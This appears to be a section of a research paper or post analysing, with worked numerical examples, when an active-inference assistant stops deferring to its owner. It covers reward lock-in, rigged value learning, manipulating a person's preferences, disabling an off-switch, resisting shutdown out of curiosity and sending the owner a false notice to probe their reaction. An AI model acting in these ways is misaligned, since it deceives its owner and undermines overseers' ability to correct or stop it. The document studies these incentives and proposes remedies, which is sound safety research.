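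Carroll and colleagues point out that training a system on a reward model learned at the start can have this effect, which they call reward lock-in. The system keeps serving the wishes the person had when it learned them. It could notice that the person had changed their mind and still have no reason to comply. In the merge example, an assistant that served the owner's wishes as of January would need no more answers about them in June.

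### New kinds of project

The owner can also bring the assistant new types of work. With 100 projects of one type, the assistant in the numerical example deferred 4.2 times on average. If the 100 projects were split evenly among ten unrelated types, and the assistant started at 60 per cent on each, it would defer about 28 times. If every project were of a new type, it would defer on all of them.

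Active inference favours this pattern of asking. Da Costa and colleagues expect an agent in a novel environment to explore until it has enough information to pursue its preferences safely. The pattern depends on the agent recognising that something is new. If the assistant treats a payroll merge as just another database merge, it will apply the 99.9 per cent confidence it gained from customer lists and won't ask. But the types may really be related, and then what the assistant learned about one applies to the other, so it needs fewer than 28 answers.

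### Possibilities nobody listed

An agent could in principle keep asking because it suspects the truth is something it hasn't considered. Current active inference models can represent this only in part. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a designer generally doesn't know the process that generates an agent's data, and so can't be sure that any list of explanations includes it. They suggest priors over an unlimited range of model structures, and models in which the structure of the world can change over time. These would let an agent add a new explanation for the owner's halts. However, they say that no one has yet developed agents that can represent others whose models of the world differ from their own.

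*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) tests a more limited method. Its agent starts with spare slots for new contexts, and a later step can remove any slots it doesn't need. On a mechanical system with three support conditions, an agent with five slots did about as well as one with three. An assistant could likewise use a spare slot for an unfamiliar kind of wish, but it could represent only as many kinds as it has slots.

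Methods for learning structure can also end learning. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that has to work out a hidden rule. It looks at three coloured balls one at a time, names a colour, and learns whether it was correct. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball's colour is the right answer. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules, and its expected free energy includes a term for what each observation would reveal about which rule is true.

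Once the odds in favour of one rule exceed about nine million to one, the agent adopts it and stops experimenting. The designer can also multiply the agent's evidence counts, for example by 512, to suppress further interest in novelty. In one of 64 games, the agent adopted the wrong rule on the sixth of 32 trials. That error rate is far higher than odds of nine million to one would imply. The true rule was always on the list of candidate rules, and Friston and colleagues describe how to draw up that list as an outstanding issue.

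A designer could add a catch-all possibility. Suppose the assistant would otherwise be 99.2 per cent sure about a project, but reserves a 3 per cent probability for an unknown problem that would make the project worth −100. Acting at once is then worth 6.54. If the owner would spot such a problem nine times in ten, deferring is worth 8.35, so the assistant defers. If the owner couldn't see the problem and would approve the project as readily as a good one, deferring is worth 5.95, so the assistant acts.

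Even with the observant owner, one approval cuts the 3 per cent risk to about 0.3 per cent, and the assistant then handles the next project alone. It would keep deferring only if it believed that every project brought a new 3 per cent risk. The designer would have to choose that figure, the size of the loss and the owner's chance of spotting the problem, even though nobody can describe the problem.

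### An owner who repeats a mistake

An assistant can also stop learning too early because it counts the same evidence twice. In the numerical example, a second approval raises its belief from 93.1 to 99.2 per cent because the owner's mistakes are independent. If the second answer only repeats the first, perhaps because the owner misunderstands what a merge does, the correct belief is still 93.1 per cent. An assistant that treats the two answers as independent would then put its chance of being wrong at 0.8 per cent when it is about 7 per cent.

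Partial repetition has a smaller effect. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the second answer copies the first, two approvals justify a belief of 95.9 per cent.

People often repeat their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that these systematic departures from rationality mislead methods that treat errors as random noise. More answers from the same owner would make this assistant more confident but no more accurate.

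A second opinion would help, but the assistant might not ask for one. Suppose the firm's accountant is also right 90 per cent of the time, and the accountant's mistakes are independent of the owner's and of each other. By the thresholds in the numerical example, an assistant at 93.1 per cent should defer to the accountant if at least two projects remain, but at 99.2 per cent it defers only if at least 18 remain. So with two to 17 projects left, the double counting stops the assistant from consulting the one person who could correct the mistake.

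### Steering the teacher

So far the assistant has taken the owner's answers as they come. If it can influence them, it may prefer answers that leave it with an easy goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to cakes being good and to deaths being good, and it can ask which is right before it acts. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the answer:

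| How the agent evaluates its options | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, evenly divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will hold when it acts | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will hold, when it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent avoids asking because its later self would act on values it doesn't fully share now. With that corrected in the second row, the agent asks. In the last row, it avoids asking again. It already knows what the answer would be, but its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer, and until then it can count three deaths as worth 1.5. If cakes were the easier option, it would go to great lengths to be told that cakes are good.

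Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every possible goal *u*, every action *a* and every fact *h*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right} \mid h, a)\big] = P(u \text{ is right} \mid h)$$

The agent's current values must equal the average of the values it would hold after taking the action, taken over what it might learn. If the agent can predict how its values will change, it must change them now. Beliefs satisfy this rule under Bayesian updating, so an assistant that treats the owner's wish as a fact about the world will satisfy it too. The rule fails when a designer defines the right goal as whatever the owner says when asked, because the assistant can then choose when and how to ask.

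The rule has to hold given every fact *h*, not just on average. Suppose cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the easier option, and the agent expects to hear that the harder one is right. Its average belief in each goal stays at one half, but it would rather not listen, because it expects 1 after hearing this and 1.5 otherwise.

An assistant can obey this rule and still change the owner, if the owner's wishes can change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but afterwards he values each one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure on.

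The office assistant that prefers a satisfied owner has a similar incentive. Suppose the owner wants merges that lose no records, and the assistant manages this 80 per cent of the time. With preferences of 0.9 for a satisfied owner and 0.1 for a dissatisfied one, each merge has an average pragmatic value of −0.54. Persuading the owner not to mind lost records would raise the value to −0.11. If the persuasion first caused one extra complaint, the total would fall by about 2.2, but the assistant would recover this over five merges.

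Planning further ahead can make such influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible states of mind and a system that can irreversibly switch them from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without switching them, a long enough planning horizon makes the switch worthwhile. But a longer horizon can also discourage influence. A recommender system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because it predicts that clickbait will make users trust it less. Sophisticated inference would reproduce either result, depending on what its model predicted about the person.

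### When an agent cannot rig its own learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out two conditions on how an agent learns its goal. A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the right reward function and the agent's history serves only as evidence about those facts:

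$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is the agent's complete history and *μ* is a possible environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent they ask. Being a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10, while being a doctor gives a reward of 1.

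| What the child expects | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | May change the answer but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid version of this problem, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents were sure to say doctor, the agent avoided them, so its goal stayed undecided. It took the banker's money and counted this as a reward of 4.9. It earned −0.1 under the goal it knew they would have given it, when it could have earned 0.9. When the mother was sure to say banker, the agent still went to ask her, because her answer counted only once it had asked.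 It earned 9.5, compared with the 9.9 it would have earned under the banker goal by going straight to the money.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Imagine an agent that will play one side in a game of chess, with a coin toss deciding which side. It should want its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse this rule so that it wants the other side to win. Under either rule, it is equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win, so the process remains unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

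An active inference agent meets the stronger condition if it treats the owner's wish as a hidden state it can't affect and updates its beliefs exactly. It then has no reason to steer what it learns, though it may still finish learning and act alone. If the designer lets the agent's actions change the wish, the agent may have a reason to steer the wish itself.

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened under some fixed course of action. For example, the goal could be whatever the owner would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the assistant on. The assistant could write its own message and put it in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the owner would have written.

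The remedy conflicts with letting the owner revise the goal later. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. Carroll and colleagues find a similar difficulty. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wishes should count, and each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One counts only the wishes a person would have developed without the AI, which excludes any better wishes the AI helped them form. If the owner turned against merges because the assistant had warned them about lost records, an assistant built this way would disregard the change.

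## Does valuing information for its own sake prolong deference?

A pure reward maximiser consults its owner only to make better decisions, so it stops asking once an answer would no longer change what it does. An active inference agent might keep asking after that point, because information gain improves its score even when it changes no decision. Friston and colleagues say that expected free energy makes an agent seek information beyond what its task requires.

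How long the agent kept deferring would depend on how much it valued information compared with reward. Information is measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms. A yes-or-no answer can give at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the amount gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss.

### Why ordinary planners need the information term

To measure the value of information, Wei compares the best planner with a naive one that never expects to update its beliefs. A third planner, which uses ordinary expected free energy, also plans as if it will observe nothing, but it adds information gain to the reward.

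The naive planner assigns no value to asking the owner a question, because asking brings no reward by itself and the planner doesn't account for using the answer later. The information term gives the question some value, as a rough substitute for the reward the answer would later bring.

Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward each of the two simpler planners loses compared with the best one. Both limits include a term proportional to the information the best planner expects to gain and to the square of the planning horizon. The limit for the expected free energy planner is lower by an amount proportional to the same information and to the horizon, not its square. For example, with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, and each step counting for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the reduction is about 5 per cent of that term. These are worst-case limits, so the lower one doesn't guarantee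 better performance on a particular task.

The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Preferences are strong enough that, on average, a new observation adds at least as much pragmatic value as it removes in epistemic value.
2. The simpler planners don't reach any situation more than a fixed number of times as often as the best planner does.
3. The expected free energy planner disagrees with the best planner's choices no more than the naive planner does.
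4. Every observation brings an expected information gain of at least 2 nats.

The last assumption excludes the numerical example, since a yes-or-no answer gives at most 0.69 nats. An observation would need at least eight possible values to give 2 nats. Wei makes this assumption partly for mathematical convenience, and notes that in many problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the three planners behave almost alike.

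### What the term adds to sophisticated inference

A sophisticated planner's score for asking already includes any improvement the answer brings to later decisions, so the information term becomes an extra bonus. Wei makes the preference for an observation proportional to exp(*λR*), where *R* is its reward. The agent's score for an action *a* at belief *b*, with higher scores now better, is then proportional to

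$$R(b,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{IG}(b,a)$$

Here *R(b,a)* is the expected reward and IG is the expected information gain in nats. The weight 1/*λ* is the amount of reward that the agent values as much as one nat. As *λ* increases, the agent approaches a pure reward maximiser. If *λ* is too low, the agent may gather too much information and do its task less well, though Wei says this depends on the environment.

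The bonus also changes how the agent values certainty. More certain beliefs are generally worth more to a reward maximiser because they allow better decisions. But the bonus can attract the agent to situations where it is uncertain, because it has more to learn there, even if it doesn't need the information.

### The price of a nat

The table shows how large the bonus must be for a one-step planner to defer at different beliefs in the numerical example.

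| Belief that the projects are worth +10 | Information in the next answer (nats) | Loss from deferring instead of acting | Price per nat needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.355 | None | None |
| 93.1% | 0.106 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 99.2% | 0.014 | 0.92 | 65 |
| 99.9% | 0.0016 | 0.99 | 620 |

When the assistant places a value of 10 on information, it defers after one approval but not after two. Raising that value to 100 extends deference by only one more approval. A fixed bonus for information therefore makes deference last longer, but deference still ends.

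A planner that looks further ahead also counts the bonuses from later answers, but their total is limited. The information an agent expects to gain from all its future observations cannot exceed its initial uncertainty, a fact used in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026). With an initial probability of 60 per cent, that uncertainty is 0.67 nats. If each nat is worth 10, all the bonuses together are worth at most 6.7. Each deferral loses 1 on average compared with knowing the truth, so the bonuses can make up for fewer than seven extra deferrals, whether there are 100 projects or 1,000.

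Li and colleagues also prove that an agent's beliefs converge on the truth if, at each step, it gives information enough weight that the information from at least one available action makes up for that action's expected loss. The smallest sufficient weight is a loss divided by an information gain, like the values in the table. The proof assumes that the agent considers the truth possible and that its observations can distinguish the truth from the alternatives.

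One of their suggestions is to raise the weight on expected information gain when that gain becomes small. This could keep the assistant deferring indefinitely, but the weight would have to rise about ninefold with each further approval. The bonus for an answer would then stay at about 1 however little the answer revealed. In effect, the designer would be giving the assistant a fixed bonus for deferring, which they could do without an information term.

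Li and colleagues also recommend starting with a high weight on information and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident, because too much curiosity reduces performance. In a simple test problem, among weights high enough for the agent to learn, lower ones led to smaller losses.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* reaches a similar result for agents that learn how their actions change the world. After *n* trials of an action, another trial yields information roughly proportional to 1/*n*, but the error in the agent's estimate shrinks only as 1/√*n*. The bonus for gaining information therefore fades before the agent has corrected its mistakes. For any fixed weight on information, there is a small decision problem in which the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of being misled by early results and trying the best action only a limited number of times, however long the task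 lasts.

The remedy is to base the bonus on the square root of the information gain, which amounts to giving information more weight as the agent learns. The result doesn't concern deference, but one can apply the same remedy to the assistant. The weight needed to keep it deferring would then roughly triple with each further approval instead of rising ninefold, so deference would still end.

Changing wishes make a bigger difference. Suppose again that the projects' value has a 5 per cent chance of switching between one project and the next. The assistant's belief before each answer then never exceeds 94.4 per cent, so an answer always brings at least 0.088 nats of information, and deferring never loses more than 0.44. With a fixed bonus of 5 per nat, a one-step planner would consult the owner about every project indefinitely. Without the bonus, it would skip some of them. Valuing information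 for its own sake can therefore sustain deference as long as there is something new to learn about the owner.

### Whether the bonus belongs in the score

Researchers disagree about whether expected free energy has one justified definition, and the choice of definition affects whether the assistant is curious at all. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) compares two definitions. If risk concerns observations, the score includes information gain, but the paper finds that nobody has rigorously justified this definition. If risk concerns hidden states, the definition can be justified by assuming that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, but the version with information gain does not follow from it.

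With the second definition, the assistant in the example doesn't value information about the owner for its own sake. Asking doesn't change what the owner wants, so risk is the same whether the assistant asks or not. Ambiguity counts against asking, because the owner's errors make the answer partly unpredictable. This penalty is 0.325 nats whatever the assistant believes, so a one-step planner with this score would choose not to ask. A planner that looked further ahead might still ask so that it could use the answer.

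Champion and colleagues also show that an agent's preferences over states and over observations can't be set independently. For instance, if the owner's visible reaction misrepresents their real view 10 per cent of the time, the agent's preference for seeing a satisfied owner can be no stronger than 0.9 to 0.1. This limits how far a designer could raise *λ* to suppress the agent's curiosity.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* defends the information terms differently. It proves that minimising free energy produces planning by expected free energy when certain terms, called "epistemic priors", are added to the agent's model. It treats the versions with preferred states and preferred observations as two distinct cost functions. On this account, an assistant's curiosity comes from priors that its designer adds, so the designer decides how much curiosity it should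 have.

### Listening without obeying

Even a large bonus rewards the assistant only for hearing the owner's answers, not for obeying them. At 93.1 per cent, a bonus of 10 per nat raises the value of deferring on the next project from 8.31 to 9.38, and the value of disabling the switch and still hearing the answer from 8.62 to 9.69. Disabling the switch stays ahead by 0.31 whatever the bonus per nat.

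The best reply is again that an owner who is locked out may stop answering, which matters more to a curious assistant. With the information bonus set at 10, the one-step planner leaves the switch working unless it thinks the owner is more than 71 per cent likely to keep answering after being locked out. Without the bonus, it would disable the switch however likely it thought the owner was to keep answering.

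Carey and Everitt give this reply some formal support. They prove that in some circumstances an agent must let the person give an accurate instruction, and then follow it, to reliably shut down when it should. The result applies only to an agent that is uncertain about the person's values and does not shut down indiscriminately.

### Curiosity as a reason against shutdown

An agent learns nothing after someone switches it off, so curiosity can give it a reason to resist. Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 60 per cent and has two projects left. The owner says no to the first and orders the assistant to shut down for good. Its belief falls to 14.3 per cent. It could resist and ask about the last project, which would be worth 0.43 because the first no may have been a mistake. If resisting loses 1, an assistant that doesn't value information for its own sake shuts down. But the answer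 would also provide 0.194 nats of information. If the assistant values each nat at 10, asking is worth 2.37, so it resists.

The incentive grows with the amount there is to learn. If the Minecraft assistant considers 10⁴⁰⁰ goals equally likely, it has about 921 nats of uncertainty, compared with 0.67 in the example, so it would give up far more information by shutting down. It may also be curious about the rest of what it models, including facts unrelated to the user.

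A designer can respond by giving the agent preferences that make shutdown acceptable. One option is to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, as Soares and colleagues proposed. For a curious agent, this indifference would have to cover the information bonus as well as the task. Another option is to use the ranking in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, if the designer also ranks access to the switch above curiosity.

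Because the total information is limited and expected free energy measures preferences and information in the same unit, an ordinary preference for complying can outweigh everything the agent expects to learn. In the office example, odds of about two to one in favor of complying are enough. With 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals, the odds must exceed 10⁴⁰⁰ to one. The preference must also outweigh the value of the task. If the hidden facts keep changing, the information has no fixed limit, and a strict ranking would be safer.

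Pausing the agent instead of shutting it down permanently would also weaken its incentive to resist, since it could continue learning later. *The Off-Switch Game* cites work by Orseau and Armstrong that treats the switch as an interruption that forces the agent to change its policy. If interruptions aren't too frequent, some learning methods still find the best policy for the original task.

### Reactions the owner would rather avoid

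A curious assistant might also provoke the owner to see how they react. Suppose the last project is finished and the assistant is still 93.1 per cent sure that the owner wanted it. Nothing it learns now can affect a decision. Asking the owner would yield 0.106 nats of information. The assistant could instead send a false notice that someone had reversed the merge, and watch whether the owner was upset or relieved. If the reaction revealed the owner's real view, this would yield 0.251 nats. If the assistant values each nat at 10, the false notice is worth about 1.4 more than the question, so the assistant sends it unless it counts the owner's distress as a loss greater than that difference.

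The bonus can even give the assistant a reason to keep the owner's wishes unsettled, because the assistant would have more to learn if it could make the owner less sure of what they wanted.

The natural remedy is to count unwelcome probing as a loss. Li and colleagues tested a similar score on tracing a chemical plume to its source, using sensors that can't measure above a certain level. Their agent valued information about the source but subtracted the probability that a reading would be too high. That penalty cannot exceed 1, so with enough weight on information, the agent could choose a reading that was certain to break the limit. When readings revealed little about the source, more weight on information helped, but too much made the agent's estimates worse.

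The designer would also have to know what upsets the owner. Li and colleagues show that errors in the agent's estimate of its losses can add to the total loss at every step. They also warn that the agent can stop learning if a penalty rules out too many observations. An assistant that avoided every unpleasant reaction would rarely ask questions that might lead the owner to object. If the designer ranked truthfulness above curiosity, the assistant would not send the false notice, though it might still ask honest questions that the owner would rather not answer.
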